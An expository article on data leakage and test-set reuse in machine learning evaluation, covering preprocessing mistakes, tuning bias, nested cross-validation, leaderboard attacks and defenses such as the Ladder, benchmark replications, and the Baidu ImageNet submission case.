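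The survey also suggests that readers often cannot tell whether a paper avoided the mistake. Of 71 papers proposing oversampling methods, 34 report resampling only the training data and 36 do not say. In the remaining paper, the reported number of synthetic examples implies that the researchers oversampled the whole data set.

Class weighting handles rare classes without the leak. It makes errors on the rare class count for more during training and adds no examples. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predicting which telephone customers will leave, ran class weighting and SMOTE in the same faulty order and found that only SMOTE inflated the score.

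### How much each mistake adds

Sharma's main experiment compares five mistakes under the same conditions. It uses six public data sets and two synthetic ones, each with 150 to 6,366 rows. For each data set, Sharma made five random splits and trained a logistic regression, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a random forest on each split. Sharma paired every run containing a mistake with a correct run on the same split, for a total of 600 comparisons (8 data sets × 5 splits × 3 models × 5 mistakes).

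To test feature selection, Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each data set and let the program choose up to 25 features. The target-encoding test used a meaningless category with about five rows per value. Sharma deleted 20 percent of the entries to test imputation, and copied 20 percent of the test rows into the training set to test the effect of duplicates.

| Mistake | Average inflation in AUC points | 95% confidence interval |
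|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection before the split | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Test rows copied into the training set | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling before the split | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Imputation before the split | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The effects varied widely around these averages. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs but 0.01 on a wine data set, where the correct AUC was already 0.997 and could hardly rise. The median over the eight data sets was only about 0.7 points. The effects also depended on the type of model. Copied rows added 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorize single examples, but 0.65 for logistic regression. Early feature selection added more for logistic regression (about 2.5 points) than for random forests (0.74).

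The ranking of the mistakes is more useful than the exact figures, because Sharma chose how much noise to add and how small to make the categories. With 5,000 noise features and 50 examples, as in the textbook simulation, early feature selection inflates the score by far more than two points. Roth's study of 2,047 data sets independently supports the near-zero result for scaling.

Moscovich and Rosset prove that preparing data can bias an estimate even when the preparation uses no labels. They were responding to the common belief that such preparation is safe, which Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman share. The Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman textbook allows one exception to the rule that features be selected within cross-validation. A researcher may keep the features with the highest variance beforehand, since this filter ignores the labels.

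Moscovich and Rosset simulated such a filter with 100 features and 15 to 45 training examples, keeping the eight features with the highest variance across the training and validation examples together. On average, the validation error was higher than the true error, so the mistake made the model look worse than it was. An extreme value in a validation example raises a feature's variance, which makes the filter more likely to keep that feature. The model's coefficient for the feature is never exactly right, and the extreme value magnifies the resulting error. In one setting with 20 to 25 training examples, a researcher relying on the validation error would have chosen always predicting zero over the fitted model, which was better on new data.

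The bias can also go the other way. Suppose there are C equally common categories, each with its own fixed outcome. The researcher merges every category that appears only once in the whole data set into a "rare" group, then trains on n rows and holds out one. For the rare group, the model predicts zero, the average outcome over all categories.

The held-out row counts toward its own category's total. Its category is therefore rare only if none of the n training rows belongs to it, which has probability (1 − 1/C)ⁿ. A new row does not count toward the total, so its category is rare if it appears zero times or once among all n + 1 rows. The difference makes the estimated error too low by

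(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

With 20 categories, 20 training rows and outcomes scaled to have a variance of 1, the estimated squared error is 0.36, half the true value of 0.72. The estimate is too low even though the preparation step used no labels.

These results are compatible with Sharma's because the conditions differ. Moscovich and Rosset applied their filter to data with at least twice as many features as training examples, while every data set in Sharma's scaling and imputation tests had far more rows than features. In all three of Moscovich and Rosset's main examples, the bias vanishes as the number of examples grows while the number of features or categories stays fixed. For a simplified filter that keeps one feature, they prove that the bias approaches p/n, where n is the number of training examples and p, the number of features, is very large.

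The steps also differ in how much one row can change them. A single row can decide whether a category counts as rare, but it barely changes an average. With 400 training rows and 100 test rows, including the test rows typically shifts a column's mean by about 2 percent of a standard deviation, and the shift is the same for every row. Even so, Moscovich and Rosset also found a bias from scaling before the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak features. In Sharma's benchmark, the largest effect of either label-free step was a 0.65-point drop from imputation, on the synthetic data set with the most features.

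If a published study scaled its data before splitting off the test set, the resulting error is usually small as long as the study had many more examples than features. But if it selected features or applied target encoding before the split, that is a reason to rerun the analysis.

### Features that stand in for the answer

A feature can be illegitimate even if every step is fitted on the training set. It may stand in for the answer, or its value may date from after the outcome the model is supposed to predict. For example, the hypertension study used patients' blood-pressure drugs as an input. The same pattern appears in the training and test sets, so the test score does not reveal the problem.

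Some illegitimate features have ordinary names. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman plot the rate of coronary heart disease against blood pressure. The rate rises at high pressures, but also at the lowest ones. They explain that the data are retrospective, and some patients had already been treated to lower their blood pressure. A model trained on these records could learn that low blood pressure is a sign of heart disease. That would help it recognize treated patients in the test set, but it would mislead a doctor trying to predict who will become ill.

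Searching for features that predict the label suspiciously well can find a close stand-in for the label, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only for the disease. The search would probably miss the blood-pressure readings, which are only slightly distorted. The researcher has to find out when each value was recorded and whether the same value would exist at prediction time. This is harder when a database overwrites old entries, because a row dated January may contain a value from June.

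Whether a feature is legitimate also depends on what the model is claimed to do. A list of prescriptions is a fair input for a program that searches hospital records for patients with a missing diagnosis, but not for one meant to detect hypertension before a doctor has diagnosed it.

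## Choosing models and settings without the test set

Once the inputs are ready, the researcher trains many candidate models and usually keeps the one with the best score. That score is too high on average because it is usually partly due to luck, and the researcher can calculate the size of the excess.

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make their errors independently. On 1,000 test examples, each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points. Each score is right on average, but the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best score therefore averages about 82.4 percent. On a fresh test set, the same model would average 80 percent.

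This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Quadrupling the number of test examples halves the standard error, and therefore the excess.

Real candidates tend to fail on the same hard examples, which makes the excess smaller. Each score's chance error has a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts inflate the best score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the 20 models give an excess of 1.2 points instead of 2.4.

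Inflation also shrinks when the candidates differ in quality. A model that is ten points better than its rivals will win on almost any test set of this size, so luck has little effect on which model wins. The winner's lead over a randomly chosen candidate combines real improvement with inflation, and an experiment has to separate the two to measure the inflation.

### Validation sets and nested cross-validation

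Choosing a model and its settings on a validation set, then scoring the chosen model on a test set, works well when there is enough data to make both sets large. With few examples, researchers often tune by cross-validation instead, and some then report the chosen model's cross-validation score as its performance.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how misleading that score can be. They simulated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 samples split evenly between two classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. They tuned two kinds of classifier on each data set. The shrunken centroids classifier pulls the class averages toward each other by an adjustable amount, then assigns each sample to the class with the nearest average. The support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes and had two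 settings to tune.

For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon selected features afresh in every fold, which avoided the mistake in the gene studies. Only the choice of settings used all the data. The lowest cross-validated error was still below 30 percent on 38 percent of the data sets, compared with 18.5 percent for shrunken centroids. Random guessing on 40 samples would produce an error that low only about 0.3 percent of the time. On new samples, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

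Nested cross-validation corrects this by repeating the tuning inside each fold. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other four folds for every candidate setting, and pick the setting with the best average score.
3. Train a model with that setting on all four folds.
4. Score the model on the fold set aside in step 1.
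5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.
6. To build the final model, run the selection in step 2 on all the data, then train on all the data with the winning setting.

The examples in an outer fold do not influence the setting used for the model tested on them. The chosen setting may differ across the five rounds, but as with the differing lists of genes, this does not invalidate the estimate.

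Varma and Simon found that the nested estimate was very close to the error on independent data, both on random data and on data with ten informative features. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports consistent results from simulations, in which nested cross-validation and a separate test set both performed at chance level on pure noise at every sample size. Nested cross-validation is older than both studies, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

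Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. With 30 candidate settings and five folds in each loop, the researcher trains 755 models to get the estimate and 151 more to get the final model. Tuning on a single validation set would take about 30. Nested cross-validation is therefore best for small data sets and models that train quickly.

Researchers also choose between kinds of classifier, which adds a second source of bias. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns against reporting only the best result from its 124 combinations of methods and settings. In principle, researchers can treat the kind of classifier as one more setting in nested cross-validation. The paper does not recommend this as a standard solution, because it takes a lot of computation and the result is hard to interpret.

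### Search budgets and seeds

A long search can make the chosen model worse, as well as inflating its validation score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, drew 1,000 samples of 64 examples each from a known distribution, which let them calculate each model's true error. On each sample, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its four-fold cross-validation error. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly, because the search had begun to fit peculiarities of the 64 examples.

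Cawley and Talbot found that this effect is often as large as the difference between learning algorithms. They conclude that experiments should compare algorithms together with their tuning procedures. Tuning usually helps, though. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in only about 10 percent of cases the chosen configuration generalized worse than the default or the first one tried.

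Researchers can limit overfitting to the validation set by fixing a search budget in advance, such as 30 random configurations for each method. This is most useful when the validation set is small or when comparing methods, since a method tried with more configurations is more likely to score well by chance. A budget does not remove the upward bias in the best configuration's validation score, so researchers still need a test set.

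Seeds should be handled differently from other settings. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as a network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. If a paper claims that a method works well, it should report the average and spread of scores over all the seeds tried, because someone who repeats the experiment should expect a typical score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten seeds will on average score about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the claim is about a particular trained network, such as one a hospital will install, the researcher can choose its seed on the validation set and report that network's test score.

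### Less obvious ways to tune on the test set

Researchers who would never run a hyperparameter search on the test set may still use it for smaller choices. One is early stopping, which ends training when the score on held-out examples stops improving. If those are the test examples, the researcher has tuned the length of training on them. Choosing the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best test score has the same effect.

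Some widely used code selects checkpoints on the same data used to report accuracy. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points to the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, which scores the network on ImageNet's validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. Many papers then report accuracy on those same images, which have become the usual test set because the official test labels are not public. The published instructions for RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, likewise keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and report that accuracy.

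A program that gives each patient a risk score needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Trying 99 thresholds on the test set and keeping the most accurate one inflates the measured accuracy, though by less than choosing among 99 separate models would. Neighboring thresholds classify almost every patient the same way, so their accuracies are highly correlated.

Researchers often try several wordings of a language model's prompt. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and a researcher compares them on 200 test questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so if the errors were independent, the best wording would score on average about 5.3 points above its true accuracy. The real gap is smaller because the wordings get many of the same questions wrong, but it can still exceed the improvement a paper claims.

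*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who try different ways of preparing their data, such as different methods of filling in missing values, and keep whichever gives the best result. Many do not realize that this is tuning, so they neither report it nor allow for it in the evaluation. Calculating several metrics and reporting only the most favorable one is also a form of selection.

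Software can block some of these shortcuts. In *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), Roth proposes a programming interface with separate commands for validation and test data. Researchers can run the validation command as often as they like, but the test command works only once per session. They could still start a new session and run it again. Roth has not yet shown that the software reduces errors in practice.

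### Roth's study of 2,047 data sets

Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* is the broadest attempt to measure how much selection adds to a score. It uses tabular binary classification data sets, with a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 features. For each mistake, Roth ran a clean workflow and a faulty one on the same data, five cross-validation folds and random seed, and recorded the difference in AUC. Roth assigned half the data sets to a confirmation group, and all the effects that could be tested there appeared again.

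The 28 main experiments and one on time-ordered data led Roth to sort leakage into four classes.

| Class | Example | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Scaling the data before the split | 0.001 or less for single steps |
| Selection | Choosing a configuration by its test score | +0.008 to +0.045 |
| Memorization | Putting copies of test rows in the training set | +0.001 to +0.073 |
| Boundary | Splitting at random when the claim is about the future | +0.023 on average with real timestamps |

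When 10 percent of the rows were duplicated, the memorization effect was smallest for naive Bayes, a simple method based on the averages and spread of each feature, and largest for single decision trees. Roth put target encoding (+0.021) in the selection class because it uses the labels. Selecting features before the split added 0.018 on 49 data sets with more than one feature for every ten rows, but only 0.001 on 72 more typical ones, which fits the evidence from the gene studies.

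In the main selection experiment, the faulty workflow chose the configuration with the highest test score among k candidates. The pool held 19 configurations: nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. The average gain in AUC was 0.022 with k = 5, 0.040 with k = 10 and 0.044 with all 19. With k = 10, the score rose on 92 percent of the data sets.

The figure of 0.040 is probably well above the true inflation, because Roth's clean workflow picked a configuration at random. Suppose half the configurations have a true AUC of 0.90 and the other half 0.80. A random pick averages 0.85, while choosing by test score on a very large test set gives 0.90. That gain of 0.05 is entirely real, and a researcher choosing on a validation set would get it too. A better baseline would have been the configuration chosen on a validation set.

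Roth recognizes this problem and uses seeds to try to separate the two parts. The same model trained with different seeds should have nearly the same true AUC, so Roth treats the gain from picking the best seed as pure luck. By this estimate, luck accounts for about 90 percent of the gain from choosing configurations at around 2,000 rows and 8 percent at 100,000 rows.

The 90 percent figure is doubtful because Roth's two seed experiments disagree. In the first, picking the best of ten seeds added 0.045. In the second, which covered 1,965 data sets, it added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. The second experiment fits theory better. Its gain for random forests rose from 0.012 with the best of five seeds to 0.026 with the best of 100, almost exactly as expected if results varied normally between seeds with a standard deviation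 of 0.0105.

The first result would require a standard deviation of about 0.029. In a separate check on random forests, Roth found a median standard deviation between seeds of only 0.0027. A few unstable data sets could raise the average well above that median, but hardly enough to explain 0.045. Roth does not reconcile the two experiments. The seeds in the first may also have changed how the data were divided, which would add variation even for logistic regression. If the smaller figure of 0.016 is right, luck accounts for at most 40 percent of the 0.040 gain. Roth's summary page, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), gives a gain of 0.08 for 100 seeds, three times the figure in the paper.

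Other results suggest that the clean and faulty workflows differed in more than the intended mistake. With k = 1, both workflows take a random configuration, so their AUCs should be equal on average, but the faulty workflow's was 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to a noisier test score, but noise alone would not lower an average. In an experiment on choosing between algorithms, the gain was 0.013 with eleven candidates and also with only one, when there was nothing to choose between.

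Roth also varied the number of rows.

| Rows | Data sets | Gain from choosing a configuration | Gain from choosing a seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 232 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 200 | 239 | 0.074 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 | 239 | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 239 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 151 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 94 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Both gains are largest on small data sets, as theory predicts. Roth concludes that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows, but the collection of data sets changes after 2,000 rows, which may explain part of the sudden drop there. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so the seed gain should fall from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000, but the reported gain is 0.007. The gain of 0.035 from choosing a configuration at 100,000 rows is probably almost all real, because in this part of the study the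 faulty workflow chose among several algorithms while the clean one used a single algorithm.

### A direct comparison with validation tuning

Fregonara and colleagues made the comparison that Roth's main experiment lacks. They trained a set of models, picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the same test set. The difference is the inflation caused by tuning on the test set, since a correct procedure would report the score of the model picked by validation accuracy. Their paper extends Fregonara's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, which covered only CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a simplified set of digits drawn as one-dimensional signals. The paper adds three language tasks from the GLUE collection: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical).

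The team tested eight kinds of network on each of the five benchmarks. They ran each kind 30 times with different data splits, and each run tried 30 random configurations, including the seed, for a total of 36,000 trained models. The last column below applies the formula for the maximum to 30 equally good models with independent errors.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation, in accuracy points | Range over eight networks | Predicted for independent errors |
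|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.5 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3.7 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 4.2 |

The measured inflation is between a quarter and a half of the predicted amount, presumably because the models shared errors and some configurations were clearly worse than others. There was no inflation in 41 percent of the runs on MNIST-1D and 48 percent on CIFAR-10, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration.

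The team also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images from a replication of the benchmark. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16 percent and the test-tuned models 86.12 percent, so tuning on the test set did not produce better models.

Fregonara and colleagues call the score inflation from tuning on the test set mild because it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark. This comparison understates the harm of test tuning. Repeating an experiment averages out the variation between runs but not the inflation, which always raises the score.

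Their stronger finding is that tuning every network on the test set barely changed how the eight networks ranked. Averaged over the runs, the order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbors with almost equal scores swapped places. The top network never changed. Rankings from individual runs were less stable. Test tuning reversed an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs, but two correctly tuned runs differed by more, between 2.5 and 7.2 pairs.

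The networks kept their order because their scores all rose by a similar amount. When the team tuned one network on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 networks overtook at least one rival. Giving some networks more tuning attempts than others could also change the order, but the experiment gave each network 30. The team used random search, in which earlier scores do not guide later choices. Fregonara and colleagues expect that a search guided by earlier scores, or a person adjusting settings by hand, could inflate scores more. The experiment also did not test what happens when many research groups tune on one test set over several years.

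In both studies, tuning on the test set made absolute scores too high, and the problem was worst when data were scarce. The Delft figures are better estimates of the inflation, because Roth's include real improvement. Only the Delft study tested the effect on rankings, which depends on whether all methods are tuned the same way. If a new method tuned on 750 test examples beats a validation-tuned rival by one point, the tuning alone could account for the lead. But on CIFAR-10, with about 11,000 test images, a one-point lead is roughly eight times the average inflation from trying 30 random configurations.

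## Reusing a shared test set: leaderboards and competitions

Tuning on a test set can extend beyond one project. On a public benchmark, thousands of researchers test on the same examples for years, and each can look at earlier scores before building the next model. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, in which models come to fit those particular test examples because earlier scores guided later choices, even if nobody trains on the examples.

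Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error for a single model chosen independently of the test set. For k models fixed in advance, the probability that at least one score is off by t or more is at most k times as large, or 2k·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

t = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

The margin grows slowly with the number of models, because that number is inside a logarithm. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

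The argument requires a much larger count if each model depends on earlier scores. A different first score would have led to a different second submission, so the calculation has to include every model that might have been submitted. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so there are up to (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ possibilities for the last of k submissions. Replacing k with a number of this size makes the margin grow roughly like √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples, the margin is about 68 percentage points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

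### The majority-vote attack

The loss of a guarantee does not prove that scores will go wrong. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that they can, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose the n test labels are coin flips, so that every answer sheet has a true accuracy of 50 percent. The leaderboard keeps the labels secret and reports only scores. The attacker then does the following:

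1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Whenever a sheet scores below 50 percent, flip all its answers.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the sheets give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring sheets, but flipping them makes use of all k.

A random sheet's score has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Its average distance from 1/2 is √(2/π) standard deviations, or 1/√(2πn). Flipping the sheets that score below 1/2 leaves every sheet at or above 1/2, so a sheet then answers any given question correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). For n = 1,000 this is only 51.3 percent.

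The vote adds up these small advantages. On one question, the number of correct votes has a mean of k/2 + k/√(2πn) and a standard deviation of about √k/2. The mean is therefore above the k/2 votes needed for a majority by

(k/√(2πn)) / (√k/2) = √(2k/(πn))

standard deviations. Using the normal approximation, the expected score of the final sheet is

Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. For n = 1,000 and k = 500, this is Φ(0.564), or 71 percent. On new questions, the same method of answering would still be right half the time.

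The best of the 500 random sheets alone would score only about 55 percent. When k is small compared with n, the attack's gain over 50 percent is about √(k/n)/π, so it grows at the rate the theory allows. The gain shrinks only slowly as the test set grows, and with 10,000 questions, 500 submissions still yield 57 percent.

Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places. Honest competitors may well take a similar step by combining the models that did best on the leaderboard, although they do not submit random answers.

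### Two algorithms that protect a test set

Both of the best-known remedies limit what researchers learn from each score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. Researchers can do anything they like with the training set, but they can reach the holdout set (here, the test set) only through a program called Thresholdout. They ask it for an average, such as a model's accuracy:

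```
choose a tolerance T and a budget B
for each query, while B > 0:
    a = average on the training set
    b = average on the holdout set
    if |a − b| is within T, give or take random noise:
        report a
    else:
        report b plus random noise
        B = B − 1
```

(The paper's introduction gives the second answer as a noisy training average, apparently by mistake, since the researcher already knows that average.)

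If the two averages agree, the researcher learns only that they agree. The noise keeps any single holdout example from having much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay accurate for a number of queries exponential in n, the size of the holdout set, as long as the researcher overfits at most on the order of n² times. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a summary for Google's research blog, states that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the size of the holdout set, so doubling the set allows about four times as many.

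Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder specifically for leaderboards:

```
choose a step size η
best = infinity
for each submission:
    e = error rate on the hidden labels
    if e < best − η:
        best = e, rounded to the nearest multiple of η
    report best
```

If a submission does not beat the previous best score by at least η, the leaderboard returns the previous best score. This hides the small differences between scores that the majority-vote attack depends on.

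The Ladder guarantees that the reported best score stays close to the true error rate of the best model so far, but not that every submission gets an accurate score. With step size η, the reported score can improve at most about 1/η times, which greatly reduces the number of models that might have been submitted. A smaller η gives finer scores but increases that number. With the best choice of η, the reported score is off by at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than about √(log k/n), even for models fixed in advance.

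This guarantee is weak for contests of ordinary size. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test examples, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a margin of about 16 points, while the majority-vote attack would gain only 10 points on an unprotected leaderboard. The guarantee is more useful when there are very many submissions. With a million submissions, the margin is about 19 points, but the attack would recover virtually every label on an unprotected leaderboard.

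Blum and Hardt also give a practical version that needs no step size. It reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They call the test behind this rule a heuristic. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the final score rose no more than would be expected by chance for the best of k random submissions. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and it gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard. This suggests that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition. It doesn't suggest that this contest needed the Ladder, because little overfitting had occurred there.

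The simplest way to run the Ladder assumes each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes an improved algorithm and a new attack that does more damage to the earlier algorithms.

Few, if any, real contests appear to use either remedy. Blum and Hardt ended their paper by hoping for a trial in a live competition, and Kaggle was still reporting ordinary scores in 2019. Both algorithms also require secret labels. Anyone can download the CIFAR-10 labels, so no program can control how researchers use them.

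### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best-known evidence on research benchmarks comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). Researchers had by then been competing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. The team built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could, drawing 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the same database as the originals and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr. Published models were less accurate on the new images than on the old ones, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

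Recht and colleagues argue that these drops come mainly from a difference between the old and new populations of images, rather than from researchers overusing the old test sets. They divide the drop into three parts: adaptive overfitting to the old images, the difference between the populations, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance explains about one point at most.

To separate the other two parts, they compared older models with newer ones. The newer models' gains were larger on the new images, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made them smaller, since the makers of newer models had seen more test scores. For example, one wide ResNet beat ResNet-110 by 2.4 points on the old CIFAR-10 test set and by 4.5 points on the new one. Across all the models, each extra point on the old images went with about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking hardly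 changed.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. ImageNet's creators had shown candidate images to paid online workers, who selected those that contained a given object. Recht and colleagues did the same and recorded what share of the workers selected each image. They then built three test sets from a single pool of candidates.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy, in points |
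|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' shares | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest shares | 0.93 | +2.1 |

No one had tuned a model on any of these images, and the team had checked the labels by hand. Average accuracy still varied by 14 points, so small changes in how a team selects images can produce a drop as large as the one on ImageNet.

The experiment does not rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that such overfitting could have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the gains intact. Detecting this would take new images from exactly the same population as the old ones.

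The growing gains are also weaker evidence than they seem. When strong models are bunched near 100 percent, any harder test will spread them out, even if part of their earlier progress was overfitting. Recht and colleagues account for this with a simple model of image difficulty, which converts each accuracy to Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the number x for which Φ(x) equals the accuracy. If the new images are harder by a constant amount, every model should fall by the same amount on this scale.

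The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. The seven models in the paper's main table fall by 0.42 to 0.47, with no trend from the weakest to the strongest. On ImageNet, the two weakest methods fall by about 0.32 and six stronger networks by 0.34 to 0.36. This difference is consistent with a little adaptive overfitting on ImageNet, but also with the new images varying more in difficulty.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

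Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of a changed population because Kaggle usually divides each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but the private part decides the winner. Since nobody can adapt to private scores before the deadline, the gap between a model's two scores estimates adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) measured this gap in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

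They found little overfitting. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was usually within two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one had a split that was not truly random, three had fewer than 210 examples in one part of the test set, and one had recordings from only seven people. In the four competitions with the most submissions, which had up to 35,000 each, the gap was about one point at most, even for the top 10 percent of submissions.

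A more sensitive analysis did find signs of mild overfitting. Many gaps were larger than a random split should produce. These departures from chance were largest for the top submissions and smallest for each team's first submission, made before seeing any scores. However, with test sets of over 100,000 examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The analysis also did not account for the tendency of similar submissions to have similar gaps.

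Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse. Their result may be too reassuring for research benchmarks. Kaggle competitors have a reason not to tune to the public score because they know a second, hidden test will decide the prize, whereas researchers publishing CIFAR-10 results usually face no such test.

### Why reuse did less harm than feared

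One explanation is that researchers act like the Ladder without meaning to. Blum and Hardt suggest that if people use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they ignore the small differences that an attacker would exploit.

Another possible explanation is that researchers choose from a narrow range of models. Recht and colleagues point out that the usual workflow trains similar networks by similar methods on the same training set. These networks make many of the same errors, so choosing among them inflates the test score less, as in the Delft experiment. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring either explanation.

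*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews a 2019 paper by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, which shows that test sets with many classes are harder to overfit. On a two-class test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it rules out only one possibility.

The other comes from Arora and Zhang (2021), who ask how long a description an expert would need to rebuild the model if the expert knew the field but had learned nothing from the test set. If b bits are enough, the researcher effectively chose among at most 2ᵇ models, and the formula for fixed models applies with k = 2ᵇ. A model that takes 100 bits to describe would have a margin of about 6 points on 10,000 examples, regardless of how many submissions led to it.

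These explanations may not hold for newer benchmarks that report many scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards on which users choose how to weight several criteria. No single model is best under every weighting, so a submission can reveal information about the test set under one weighting even if it fails under another. With many criteria, the test set size needed for reliable results grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks confirmed the weakness, but the paper leaves open how often it arises in ordinary development.

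Combining many tasks can also make rankings less stable. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the best models. Rankings from the ImageNet period were much more stable. Researchers retrained the main networks of that period from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. The ranking stayed the same, which could not have been the result of overfitting to ImageNet's test images.

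### Baidu's extra submissions

Even if reuse does little harm on average, it can give an unfair advantage to a team that uses the test set more than its rivals do. The organizers of the annual ImageNet competition kept the test labels secret and allowed two submissions a week to their server. According to a statement from ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 47 submissions in that period. The team made more than 40 submissions in one five-day stretch.

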